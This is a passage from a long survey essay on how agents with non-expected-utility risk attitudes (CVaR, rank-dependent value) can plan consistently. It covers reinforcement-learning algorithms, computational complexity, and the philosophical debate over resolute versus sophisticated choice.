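
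*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a learning algorithm. The algorithm learns what to do at every threshold on a grid, so one run covers all risk levels, up to the error of the grid.

They also make learning easier. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the program gets no signal until the end, when it receives the final shortfall. Muni and colleagues instead reward each step by how much it reduces the shortfall so far. A payment of $100 when $300 remains gives an immediate reward of 100. This doesn't change which plans are best, but the program gets earlier feedback on which of its actions helped.

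### Nested measures

Some researchers make step-by-step planning work by changing the objective. They use a "nested" measure, which applies CVaR at each step to the CVaR of the next. The measures discussed so far, which apply once to the total payoff of a whole plan, are called "static".

In the running example, a nested agent with α = 1/2 values B at $0 after heads and $300 after tails. It then takes the worst half of those values, so it scores the plan to keep B at $0. It scores the plan to swap at $100, so it plans to swap, does so, and has no reason to pay the exploiter.

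This agent is consistent, but it no longer ranks plans by their worst outcomes overall. If it learned the results of the coin and the gamble at the same moment, it would score the plan to keep B at $150, though only the timing of the news would differ. A nested agent thus escapes Hammond's argument by rejecting the premise about lotteries over lotteries that Etchart-Vincent pointed out. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), a paper on programs that trade to offset financial risks, notes that the value of a nested objective generally depends on how often the program trades. The paper keeps the static objective and describes adding the accumulated reward to the state as the established way to plan for it.

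### Beyond a single threshold

CVaR is a weak objective to commit to in one respect, because it ignores all outcomes outside the worst share. In an example from Bäuerle and Ott, two plans each have an even chance of leading to a bad branch with a cost of 1. In the good branch, the first plan has a cost of 0 and the second a cost of 0.5. At α = 1/2 the two plans score the same, because the bad branch makes up the whole of the worst half. An agent that followed the second plan would incur an extra cost of 0.5 in the good branch with no benefit, though this is not a sure loss, since the plans do equally well in the bad branch.

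Spectral risk measures can avoid this. A spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, and if it puts any positive weight on level 1, which is the plain average, every improvement raises its value. The agent in the original running example, with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, uses a spectral measure. It values a lottery by averaging CVaR over all levels from 0 to 1, with weight 2α on level α.

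Each level has its own threshold, so an agent of this kind cannot store just one. The program in *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) stores a function h that combines the thresholds. It tracks the reward so far and the accumulated discount, and at each step chooses the action with the highest expected value of h applied to the final total.

For the agent with r(p) = p² and the plan to keep B, this function works out, for payoffs z between $0 and $300, as

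h(z) = 1.5z − 168.75.

After heads, A is worth h(100) = −18.75. B has an equal chance of h(300) = 281.25 and h(0) = −168.75, which averages 56.25, so the agent keeps B. The average of h over the whole plan is $168.75, the value the rank-dependent formula gave before the toss.

Finding the right function is harder than finding the right number. Moghimi and Ku's algorithm alternates between finding the best plan for the current function and finding the best function for that plan. They prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but it may not reach the highest possible score. CVaR with α = 1/2 is a special case, and with it the algorithm can get stuck in the running example. If it starts from the plan to swap, the matching threshold is $100. At that threshold swapping has the smaller shortfall, so the algorithm keeps the plan and scores $100, when it could have scored $150.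 A search over the whole range of thresholds would have found the threshold of $300.

Recent work also applies this idea to other objectives. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) studies agents that care only about the payoff at the edge of the worst share of outcomes. Their running target works like a threshold, except that the final score depends only on whether the total passed the target, not on how far it fell short. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds the accumulated cost to the state for static risk measures more generally.

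Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) give the most general treatment in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They call the carried number "stock": a starting amount plus the rewards received so far, adjusted for discounting. A starting stock of −300 corresponds to a threshold of $300. Their program predicts the whole probability distribution of future rewards from each state and stock, whereas a standard program predicts only the average. They also work out which objectives such a program can optimise. One condition is that if the agent weakly prefers each lottery in one set to its counterpart in another, it must also weakly prefer a mixture of the first set to the same mixture of the second.

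This condition is close to independence. CVaR by itself fails it, but the expected shortfall below a fixed threshold satisfies it, so the method needs the threshold first. One could ask whether an agent that stores a threshold has kept its attitude to risk or acquired a new one. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that this question also arises without thresholds, because for any plan that no other plan beats uniformly, one can construct later measures of risk under which the agent would choose to continue with it.

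Ávila Pires and colleagues built the idea into a deep reinforcement learning agent, which uses a neural network to learn what to do, and tested it in simple grid worlds and on the Atari game Pong. In Pong, they could make a single trained agent aim for different specific final scores by changing the stock it started with, without retraining it.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, extend the method to agents that would abandon their plans because of how they discount time, as well as because of their attitudes to risk. Under exponential discounting, a one-step delay always reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + t). A delay from now to the next step halves the value, but a delay from step 9 to step 10 reduces it by only an eleventh. An agent that measures t from the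 present at each step will keep changing its mind, like the consumers Strotz described. To follow its original plan, the program has to store the time elapsed as well as the stock, so that it applies the weights fixed at the start.

Moghimi and colleagues compared such an agent with one that reapplies the same hyperbolic weights from the present at each step, using 50 Atari games. The agent that kept its original weights did better in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18%. It also did considerably better than a version of the other agent that had access to the time but still reapplied the weights at each step. Much of the gain therefore came from keeping the original objective, not just from knowing the time.

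## How expensive is it to find and keep the best plan?

An agent that satisfies independence can find its best plan with little computation by working backwards through the decision tree, settling each choice as it reaches it. A non-expected-utility agent that wants the best whole plan generally cannot use this method, and its search may take very long.

### Why the best plan is not made of the best parts

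Working backwards relies on Richard Bellman's principle that every part of a best plan is itself the best plan for what remains of the tree. Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*, call a property of this kind "subtree perfectness". If the principle holds, the program can start with the last choices and work back one step at a time, keeping the better option at each choice and permanently discarding the other, so it visits each point in the tree once.

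In the running example, the program would wrongly discard B after heads because A is worth more there, so it would never evaluate the plan worth $168.75.

The right choice after heads depends on what the ticket would have paid on tails, which the agent can no longer get, so no rule that looks only at the heads branch can reliably find it. If the ticket paid nothing on tails instead of $300, the plan to keep B would be worth 0.25² × $300 = $18.75 and the plan to swap 0.5² × $100 = $25, so the agent should plan to swap. As Jaffray notes, separability and sticking to one's plan together guarantee Bellman's principle, and the resolute chooser gives up separability.

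*Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) points out that the principle fails for every criterion that allows the Allais choices. It uses a variant in which the agent gets nothing with probability 75%, and otherwise chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Many people would take the $3,000 if that were the only choice, but they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. A program that works backwards with these preferences settles on the $3,000 and misses the preferred plan, which is to try for the $4,000.

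### How fast the number of plans grows

The obvious alternative is to list every plan and compare them. Take a tree in which choices alternate with chance events, with two branches at every point. With one layer of choice there are 2 plans. With two layers, the agent makes a first choice and then needs an instruction for each result of the chance event that follows, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. With three layers there are 2 × 8 × 8 = 128. (Plans that differ only at points their own earlier choices rule out count as one.)

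| Layers of choice | Choice points | Distinct plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 341 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 349,525 | a number with 308 digits |

An ordinary computer can work backwards through the largest of these trees in under a second. It could never list the plans.

There may be a better method than listing the plans, but probably not one that is fast on every decision tree. Gilbert and Spanjaard report that Jeantet and Spanjaard proved in 2008 that finding the plan with the highest rank-dependent value in a decision tree is NP-hard. An algorithm that was fast on every tree would therefore also give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems, including many that people have tried to solve efficiently for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

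The theorem covers the worst case for rank-dependent value as a class. Many particular trees may be easy to solve, and some members of the class are easy too. Expected utility is one, and CVaR, a limiting case, is another if all the money comes at the end of the tree. For any given plan, the best CVaR threshold is always one of the possible payoffs, because the slope of the score changes only there. A program can therefore work backwards through the tree once for each payoff, using that payoff as the threshold, and keep the best result. With a thousand different payoffs, it needs a thousand passes, far fewer than the number of plans.

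### Algorithms that search for the best plan

*Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems* (Jeantet and Spanjaard, 2011) uses branch and bound for the general case. The program splits the plans into groups and calculates a ceiling on the value of any plan in each group. If the ceiling is below the value of a plan it has already found, it discards the group without examining its plans. For the agent with r(p) = p², the highest average payoff in the group is one possible ceiling, because p² is never greater than p. The method always finds the best plan, but it takes longer when the ceilings are loose, and in the worst case it may have to examine a large share of the plans.

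They also have a quicker method for agents that seek risk. It turns the search into an optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables. If the agent may pick its plan at random, those variables disappear and the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Randomising doesn't help the cautious agent with r(p) = p², because no mixture of the two plans can be worth more to it than the better plan. An even mixture of keeping B and swapping, for example, is worth $154.69 to it, less than the average of the two plans' values.

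Other departures from independence require much less computation. Gilbert and Spanjaard study weighted expected utility, which values a lottery at the average of u(x) divided by the average of w(x), where w is always positive. This rule allows the Allais choices, yet they prove that finding the best plan takes only polynomial time in the size of the tree.

One of their algorithms starts with a guess λ for the highest ratio and works backwards through the tree with the ordinary utility u(x) − λw(x). If the best plan's average is above zero, its ratio is higher than λ, so the algorithm replaces λ with that ratio and repeats. When the best average is zero, λ is the highest ratio any plan can reach.

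On random trees with 349,525 choice points, the program needed fewer than four passes on average and took 0.91 seconds. Gilbert and Spanjaard also tried it on two models of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, in which a contestant decides after each question whether to stop. The program took 0.017 seconds on a model with about 70,000 nodes and 73 seconds on one with about 80 million. These times are for weighted expected utility, and we can infer little from them about how long the program would take with rank-dependent value.

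The final λ also works as a commitment. In the tree with $3,000 and $4,000, using Gilbert and Spanjaard's functions, the best plan is to gamble and λ is 0.2. A program that stores this λ gambles when it reaches the choice, because the gamble then has an average score of 0.60 and the sure $3,000 scores 0.42. If the program recalculated the ratios, it would take the $3,000, whose ratio would be 0.808 against 0.800 for the gamble. As with the CVaR threshold, storing λ makes a long search unnecessary later, provided the program does not look for a new value.

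An agent that cannot commit does not necessarily have easier calculations. It can work backwards in a finite tree, but the calculation can be hard when it trades continuously. *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time* (Hu, Jin and Zhou, 2020) studies such an investor, who has rank-dependent preferences and foresees that they will keep changing their mind. Under the paper's conditions, the investor behaves like an expected-utility agent in a market where the reward for taking risk is scaled up or down. Finding the scaling requires solving a nonlinear differential equation, and it is hard even to prove that the equation has a solution.

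### Settling for a compromise

Some researchers look for a plan that the agent will also be content with later, rather than the best plan. Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard (2021), in *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*, weigh a plan's value at the start against the agent's incentive to abandon it. At each choice point, they measure how much worse the plan is than the best the agent could do from there, and they choose the plan whose largest weighted loss is smallest.

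This is a reasonable aim, but it may not protect the agent from an exploiter. In the running example, an agent that keeps B gives up nothing at the start and $25 after heads. If it swaps, it gives up $18.75 at the start and nothing later. If it pays the $10 fee, it gives up $10 at the start and has no later choice to make. Under a simple version of the rule that weights amounts given up at the start and after heads equally, the agent pays the fee, which is a sure loss. It keeps B only if amounts given up at the start count for more than 2.5 times as much as those given up after heads.

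Jaffray asks how an agent can avoid dominated plans while keeping some of the convenience of working backwards. Under his justifiable choice, a sophisticated agent ignores any move that belongs only to dominated plans. Finding every dominated plan would be laborious, so he suggests generating a sample of undominated ones. To find one, a program assigns every case a positive probability, which need not be accurate, and works backwards to find the plan with the highest average payoff. No plan can dominate this one, because a dominating plan would have a higher average. The program repeats this with other probabilities to find other undominated plans, and keeps only the moves that appear in at least one of them.

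Jaffray's example of how this can fail has eight possible cases and two opening moves, each followed by further choices. Four plans each have the highest average for some set of probabilities. Together they use every branch of the tree, so the rule removes no branches. The sophisticated agent then combines moves from different plans into a dominated plan.

The running example can be changed to have the same structure. Suppose an agent that has paid the $10 fee may, after either result of the coin toss, exchange whatever it holds for a one-in-ten chance of $1,000. The agent with r(p) = p² values this long shot at only $10, so it will decline whichever way the coin lands. But the plan "pay, take the long shot on tails, decline it on heads" is undominated, because it sometimes wins $1,000. So is the plan that takes the long shot on heads and declines it on tails. Paying, declining on heads and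 declining on tails therefore each belong to an undominated plan, and justifiable choice permits all three.

The agent then pays $10, declines twice, and is $10 worse off in every case than if it had refused the fee and kept B. Jaffray's guarantee covers only money pumps that return the agent to an earlier position, so an exploiter can get around the rule by adding offers that the agent will never accept.

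To rule this out, Jaffray proposes a cooperative procedure, which treats the agent at each choice point as a separate self. It again starts with a list of undominated plans and works backwards. Each self picks its favourite continuation from the list, but the procedure never combines continuations from different plans. If the self after heads favours a move from one plan and the self after tails favours a move from another, the earlier self must choose one of the two plans whole, which overrules one of the later selves. It makes this choice using its real attitude to risk. The plan chosen at the start of the tree is undominated because it comes from the list.

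The resulting plan may still not be the best one. In the running example, the agent would favour the swap after heads, so the plan it arrives at is "refuse the fee, swap", worth $150. The agent pays the exploiter nothing but does not get the plan worth $168.75.

*Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities* (Jaffray 1999) gives two later versions in which each self has a veto. Each self rejects any listed plan that is worse for it than the best listed continuation by more than a fixed tolerance, and the self at the start chooses among the plans that remain. In the running example, the agent chooses "refuse the fee, keep B" if the tolerance is at least $25. Otherwise that plan is vetoed and the agent swaps. The stricter version also keeps only the best continuation for each available move, which reduces the calculation needed.

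Both versions can end with no plan. Suppose the list contains only two plans and each self tolerates a loss of up to $20. If one plan is $30 better after heads and the other is $30 better after tails, each self vetoes the plan that is worse for it, and no plan is left. A longer list may include a plan that both selves accept, but Jaffray only hopes that it will.

Jaffray argues that a later self would accept some loss because the selves are parts of one mind and cannot hide their intentions from each other, and because all the selves who might exist at a given time share an interest in avoiding a dominated plan. A psychologist might dispute this argument about people, but the designer of a program can set how much loss a later self will accept.

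### Which attitudes to risk are cheap

*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* describes a family of risk measures for which planning stays manageable. Let X be the total cost. A measure R belongs to the family if

R(X) = min over θ of E[f_θ(X)],

where θ stands for one or a few numbers. Once θ is fixed, the agent minimises an ordinary average, so it can work backwards. The only addition it needs is the total cost so far, x. When a step costs c, the program charges itself f_θ(x + c) − f_θ(x). These charges add up to f_θ of the final total, apart from a constant. CVaR belongs to this family, with the threshold as θ.

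The added number takes little memory to store, but it can have many values. If a program can choose whether to pay 1 in the first round, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on, every history has a different total, so the program has to round the totals to keep the problem small.

The agent with r(p) = p² needs a whole function in place of θ, and most of its computation goes into finding that function before the first choice.

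So far the agent has known all the probabilities. If it has to estimate them by trying each action in each state, it also needs enough observations. For CVaR, the 2026 paper proves that a number of observations roughly proportional to

(number of states) × (number of actions) × T⁴ / (α²ε²)

is enough to find a nearly best plan, where T is the number of steps and ε is the permitted error. An agent that cares only about averages has α = 1. By this bound, one that cares about the worst half needs four times as many observations, and one that cares about the worst 5% needs 400 times as many. The agent may manage with fewer, since the theorem gives a number that suffices.

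Other cautious agents need far more data. For example, an agent might guard against every probability distribution within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of the true one. The bound on the data needed then grows exponentially with the number of steps and with the accuracy required. An agent that uses CVaR never treats a case as more than 1/α times as likely as it is, but this agent may inflate the probability of a rare disaster by a much larger factor, so it has to know the probabilities of rare events very precisely.

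Earlier work showed that, in general, the exponential dependence on accuracy is unavoidable even with a single step. Whether the dependence on the number of steps can be improved is still an open question. For some other measures of distance, the problem is statistically intractable even when the agent chooses only once.

### What it takes to keep the plan

Researchers have used theorems and timed experiments to study how hard it is to find a plan, but their claims about how hard it is to keep one rest mostly on argument. For example, Jaffray and Jeleva (2007), in *Information Processing under Imprecise Risk with the Hurwicz criterion*, assume that the agent enforces the plan it ranked best at the start, and study how it then behaves.

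One of Jaffray and Jeleva's results suggests that following the best plan can require little memory. An agent watches n draws from an urn and then decides whether to bet that the next ball is red. It knows that the share of red balls takes one of two values, but not which. It puts weight a on the worst possible average payoff and 1 − a on the best. They prove that the best plan made in advance is to bet if the number of red balls reaches a cutoff, so the agent has to store only the cutoff and a running count. If the share is 40% or 60%, and a winning bet pays twice the stake, an agent with a = 0.9 should bet after at least 8 red balls out of 10, or 53 out of 100. An agent with a = 0.5 needs only 5 out of 10, or 50 out of 100. The agent's initial pessimism therefore matters less as the evidence accumulates.

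A program that re-evaluates whole plans also has to store payoffs it can no longer get. In another of Jaffray and Jeleva's examples, changing one such payoff from 0 to 10 reverses the agent's planned choice. A program that follows a table of actions doesn't need to store these payoffs, because it already used them to write the table.

The stored plan also needs protection against later edits. A program that only looks up an entry has no reason to change it. But if part of the program compares the remaining options afresh and can write to the file, it has an incentive to change the plan. In the running example, this incentive is $25, the difference between A and B after heads. It is far larger at the urn in Raiffa's tree, where the agent values the gamble about $653,000 above the sure million after drawing a white ball. This is about 66 times the most the agent would have paid before the draw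 to have its later choice fixed, which is only $9,900 because it will probably never need that protection.

For a person, this would be a serious obstacle. A designer can often avoid it by storing the plan where the program cannot change it, which may take almost no resources however large the incentive is. The owner may still be able to change the plan, and an owner who shares the program's attitude to risk has the same incentive to do so after the white ball is drawn. Locking out the owner too would prevent them from correcting mistakes.

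Copies and successors raise a related problem. Suppose that the designer replaces the program between the toss and the exploiter's offer, and that the new version has the same attitude to risk but not the stored instruction. It compares $100 with $75 and swaps. The original program should take this possibility into account when it decides whether to refuse the fee. If the chance of losing the instruction after heads is s, refusing the fee is worth

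168.75 − 37.5s + 18.75s².

A 10% chance that the agent loses its commitment lowers the value of refusing by about $3.56. If the chance is above about 32%, refusing is worth less than $158.75, so the agent pays the exploiter $10, as it would without a commitment device.

A successor also needs the current running total, which summarises the past. Suppose an agent that maximises CVaR started with a threshold of $300, and a payment has reduced it to $150. A copy restored from an old backup would still use $300 and might choose differently. Whoever copies or replaces the program therefore has to transfer the plan, the running total and the rule against recalculating together.

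## Is keeping to the plan rational, or is it a change of preference under another name?

In the running example, a program that carries out its plan keeps B after heads, although by its own formula B is then worth $75 and A $100. Defenders of resolute choice think an agent can have good reason to do this without changing its attitude to risk. Critics think the agent either is choosing the option it likes less or has changed its preferences.

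### Cooperation between selves

The philosopher David Gauthier argues that self-interested people can do better if they are disposed to keep agreements, even when breaking one would benefit them, because others then have reason to deal with them. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 1988) connects this argument with resolute choice, where the parties are one agent's earlier and later selves.

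The running example fits the comparison well. A sophisticated agent pays the $10 fee, and each of its selves then does worse than if the agent had refused and kept B:

| | Pay the fee | Refuse the fee, keep B |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the toss | $158.75 | $168.75 |
| Value after heads | $65 | $75 |
| Value after tails | $290 | $300 |

Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, finds two conditions under which this reasoning supports keeping a resolve. Either both selves see that breaking it is costly, or both would rather keep it than bear the costs of inner conflict. (Piper also argues, against McClennen's own view, that resoluteness can be justified when neither condition holds.)

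In the urn example, the selves may have nothing to cooperate about. If nobody sells a commitment device, the sophisticated agent gambles after a white ball. The self at 9:05 then has a gamble it values at about $1,653,000, whereas the resolute plan would give it $1 million. The plan benefits the self at 8:55 by $9,900, but the later self gets nothing in return for giving up the gamble. Rabinowicz notes in *Money Pump with Foresight* that McClennen's 1990 book recommends a compromise between the selves who must carry out a plan, and a compromise need not be the plan that looked best at the start. The argument from cooperation is therefore strongest where there is an exploiter.

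The agreement between the agent's earlier and later selves is still an odd one. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self is gone by the time the later one acts, so it cannot respond if the later one breaks the agreement. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent has already avoided the fee, and swapping now would not make it pay.

McClennen denies that a resolute agent acts against its preferences. On his account, a rational agent always does what it most prefers at the time, but its preferences can depend on the plan it has adopted. It may therefore rank the same outcomes differently when it considers them apart from that plan. Preferences that vary with context are often irrational, as when people change their answer to a question because someone has reworded it. McClennen suggests that in some situations such preferences are rational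 because they are useful.

### Risks that came to nothing

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) defends the same behaviour without appealing to cooperation. His agent counts risks it has already borne. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin lands heads, which means the treat goes to Abigail. If the mother looked only at what can still happen, she would want to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, which seems reasonable.

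Gustafsson accepts that the mother's choice is reasonable but explains it differently. She cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes for her. If the decision tree treats them as different, she can decide by looking ahead, and the example does not support the idea that closed branches matter in themselves.

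In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson give a fuller account of why the mother should stick to the toss. They hold that having a chance of the treat is itself a benefit to each child. If the mother tossed again whenever the first toss favoured Abigail, Abigail's overall chance would be only 1/4 and Benjamin's 3/4, which would undo the equal treatment the first toss provided. This explanation works whether one includes fairness in the description of the outcomes or lets the past count directly.

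But Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this defence to bets on urns of unknown composition, where the agent prefers bets whose chances it knows. News about which urn is in play changes what the agent knows about its chances, and sticking to the old plan would mean ignoring that news. Unlike the mother, the agent has no lasting benefit to protect.

An agent that cares only about money seems closer to the person betting on the urn than to the mother. Once the coin has landed heads, nobody has gained anything from the $300 that tails would have paid. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an online essay, suggests that the other branch might still matter because it is like a safety net, which lets an agent take more risk elsewhere. Before the toss, when the agent has an even chance of getting $300 from tails, this is a good reason to plan on keeping B. After heads, that chance is gone, so the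 comparison gives the agent little reason to carry out the plan.

Buchak defends the sophisticated chooser by arguing that the better plan was never open to it. This defence does not require the past to matter, but it covers only agents that cannot rely on themselves to keep B. An agent that can rely on itself to keep B pays nothing, so the critic has to show that something is wrong with resoluteness itself.

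### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone explains how it is supposed to work. He finds six explanations in the literature. The table applies each one to the running example and gives a program that would behave that way.

| Approach | What happens after heads | A program that works this way |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | The agent prefers A but keeps B because that is the plan | Looks up "keep B" without consulting its ranking |
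| Revision | Adopting the plan changed the agent's preferences, so it now prefers B | Rewrites its ranking when it adopts a plan |
| Constraint | The agent can no longer swap | Deletes the routine that accepts swaps |
| Second-Order | The agent prefers A, but a higher-level preference for steadfastness prevails | Ranks its options, then lets a separate rule overrule the ranking |
| Fine-Grained | The agent prefers "B, as planned" to "A, against the plan" | Scores each outcome together with its history |
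| Conservative | The agent swaps, because it follows a plan only if it does not prefer to deviate | Uses the plan to break ties |

Gustafsson objects to the Counter-Preferential Approach on the grounds that it is irrational to choose what one likes less, all things considered. Gauthier's answer is that an agent that follows its plan after heads holds something worth $75, whereas if it had never adopted the plan, it would have paid the fee and would now hold something worth $65. Gustafsson replies that this comparison mattered before the toss but no longer does, because after heads the alternative to keeping B is an offer of $100.

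The Revision Approach avoids this problem because the agent then prefers to follow the plan. But as Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", since an agent's need to acquire new preferences to escape the pump suggests that something was wrong with the old ones.

He thinks the Second-Order Approach draws a distinction that makes no difference. The axioms of expected utility theory apply to what an agent prefers overall, and if a wish to be steadfast determines what the agent does, that wish is part of its overall preference. The agent then has a fine-grained preference, in which keeping to the plan is a feature of the outcome.

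Gustafsson objects that the Fine-Grained Approach distinguishes outcomes that should count as the same. If any difference in history could make two outcomes distinct, an agent could justify every series of choices by describing the outcomes in enough detail, and no axiom would rule anything out. He therefore proposes that outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. He argues that "B, as planned" and plain "B" are the same by this test, because having decided on something is no reason to do it after the reasons for the decision have lapsed. He adds that an agent shouldn't mind being money-pumped for its own sake, since money it can no longer save is a sunk cost.

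This limit forbids some consistent wants, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal decision theory. Someone who thinks rationality requires only consistency can reject the limit, but must then accept that the axioms also exclude much less than they seemed to.

The Conservative Approach would not save the agent in the running example, which prefers A by $25, because the approach is meant for agents that cannot compare some of their options. Suppose an agent cannot rank a job in London against one in Paris, and still cannot if the Paris job pays slightly less. It turns down the Paris job, planning to take the one in London, and is then offered the same Paris job at the lower salary. If it accepts, it ends up with a job it could have had at higher pay. A conservative agent avoids this by keeping to its plan and taking the London job.

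Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires the agent to keep to its plan, because its only reason for not planning on the worse-paid job was that the better-paid one was available, and it no longer is. A designer can make an agent keep to its plan even if rationality does not require it. A program that uses its existing plan to break ties will not mix parts of two equally good plans, as the CVaR agent could when it recalculated after the toss.

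### What changes when the agent is a program

Deleting the routine that accepts swaps is the simplest form of the Constraint Approach. Gustafsson objects that this approach misdescribes planning, since people who make a plan still feel able to break it, and he thinks they are right. The objection is fair for people but weak for programs, because a program without the routine cannot swap, however highly it would value A. If someone could restore the routine, that shows only that the designer has not yet blocked every way to deviate.

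His other objection is that the option to bind oneself adds a branch to the decision tree, so an agent that uses it to avoid a sure loss is facing a different problem from the original one.

Rabinowicz rejects this reasoning for human agents. A resolute person decides afresh at each step and could decide otherwise, so resoluteness adds no branch to the decision tree. An extra branch would be justified only if adopting a plan and carrying it out were a single decision, but "a resolute agent is not a robot". A program that has deleted the routine, or merely looks up its next action in a table, is much like a robot in this sense, so Rabinowicz's defence does not cover it and Gustafsson's complaint still applies.

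Lotito describes a condition in McClennen's theory that requires an agent to value a plan equally whether it carries the plan out step by step or a mechanism performs every step from the start. The sophisticated chooser in the running example does not meet this condition. It would accept a mechanism that refuses the fee and keeps B, which it values at $168.75, but it does not believe that it would perform the same steps itself. Software can supply the mechanism, so this agent can have the plan carried out without first becoming resolute.

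Once commitment is a branch of the tree, it can have a price, but that price also limits what an exploiter can charge. The exploiter can collect the $10 fee only from a program whose commitment costs more than $10, and exploiters do not usually control what it costs a program to store one instruction. The designer may also have installed the commitment long before the program met an exploiter. In that case, the program never has the option to swap and never faces Gustafsson's tree.

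None of this refutes Gustafsson, because he needs only one possible decision tree in which commitment is too expensive. But it makes his argument less useful for predicting what will happen to a particular program.

Rabinowicz proposes a rule called wise choice that suits agents of either kind. The agent considers only plans that it expects to carry out if it adopts them, and it picks the best of these. Unlike the sophisticated chooser, it allows that adopting a plan may affect what it does later. In the running example, a wise agent refuses the fee if it expects to keep B and pays it otherwise. The rule works well only if the agent predicts its later choices accurately, but a program can sometimes check the code that will make those choices, which gives it better evidence than a person has about their own willpower.

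### A preference for whole trajectories

In the discussion under *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley summarises Gustafsson's objections as a dilemma. When the time comes to follow the plan, the resolute agent either acts against its current preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed its preferences, which does not defend the ones it started with.

The essay's author replies that some agents neither override their preferences nor revise them. The example, from ergodicity economics (a programme associated with Ole Peters), is an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. According to the author, this agent's preference always concerned its whole trajectory, meaning the entire series of bets and results, so it prefers the same strategy at every step. It seems to act against its preferences only if one assumes that its real preferences are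 about what remains of the trajectory. The author holds that rejecting independence means rejecting this assumption.

The core of the reply is coherent. A program that evaluates plans from the starting point fits the author's description. It ranks the plans the same way after the coin lands heads as it did before the toss, and it acts on that ranking. McClennen held much the same view in 1988, distinguishing an agent's preferences for actions from its preferences for outcomes considered separately.

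But an agent can reject independence and still accept separability. A sophisticated chooser with r(p) = p² violates independence, yet its preferences after heads depend only on what can still happen. The author's agent also gives up separability, and this needs its own defence. The author cannot easily defend it by including the plan in the description of the outcomes, because they object in the same discussion that no behaviour could violate independence if one could redescribe outcomes freely.

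The growth-rate agent is also a poor test case. Where each bet multiplies wealth, the essay says, maximising growth means maximising the average logarithm of wealth. That is an expected utility, so within such a setting the agent satisfies independence. Suppose an agent with this utility function and W dollars of its own faces the running example. It prefers B to A if

½·log(W + 300) + ½·log(W) > log(W + 100),

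which is true whenever W is above $100. This comparison is the same before the toss and after heads, whatever tails would have paid. The agent sticks to its plan because it is never tempted to leave it. According to the essay, such an agent violates independence because its utility function depends on the kind of process it faces: if bets add fixed amounts instead of multiplying wealth, it maximises average wealth. To show that resoluteness protects it, one would need a tree in which that change of function makes it want to abandon its plan.

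The agent with r(p) = p² is a real test, and it shows that a preference for whole trajectories doesn't settle where the trajectory begins. If it begins before the toss, keeping B is ahead by $18.75, but if it begins after heads, swapping is ahead by $25. The ranking is the same in both cases, and nothing in it favours one starting point over the other. The essay also appeals to updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything, and so begin as early as possible. A designer can settle the matter by storing a starting point in the program, but that stored fact is then part of what makes the program keep B.

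In *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) study agents that judge each later choice by its effect on the whole plan, holding fixed what the plan prescribes in every other branch. They prove that such an agent always wants to continue with its best plan. But it may also be willing, at every step, to continue with a plan that is not its best. This cannot happen if its preferences are decomposable, which roughly means that if the agent would gain neither by changing the plan in one branch alone nor by changing it in the remaining branches alone, it would not gain by changing both.

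Rank-dependent value with r(p) = p² lacks this property. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and, however it lands, the agent can choose between $100 for sure and a 75% chance of $200.

| Plan | Value before the toss |
|---|---|
| Take the sure money after both results | $100 |
| Gamble after one result only | $90.63 |
| Gamble after both results | $112.50 |

An agent that has adopted the first plan will see no reason to leave it after heads or after tails, because gambling after only one of the two results would lower the plan's value to $90.63. So it carries out a plan worth $100 when it could have had one worth $112.50. An agent that considered only what lay ahead would have done better, since it would value the gamble at $112.50 after either result and take it. A stable preference for whole trajectories keeps an agent on a good plan only if the agent has already found one, which requires comparing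 whole plans at the start.

### Commitment without binding

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* starts from a puzzle like Thornley's. Commitment seems redundant if an agent prefers the option it has committed to, and irrational if it doesn't. Yet an agent that cannot commit to an option it likes less will miss some benefits. For example, someone may want a comfortable retirement but prefer, each month, to spend a little now and leave the saving to their future selves. If every self reasons this way, none of them saves, though each would have preferred that they all save.

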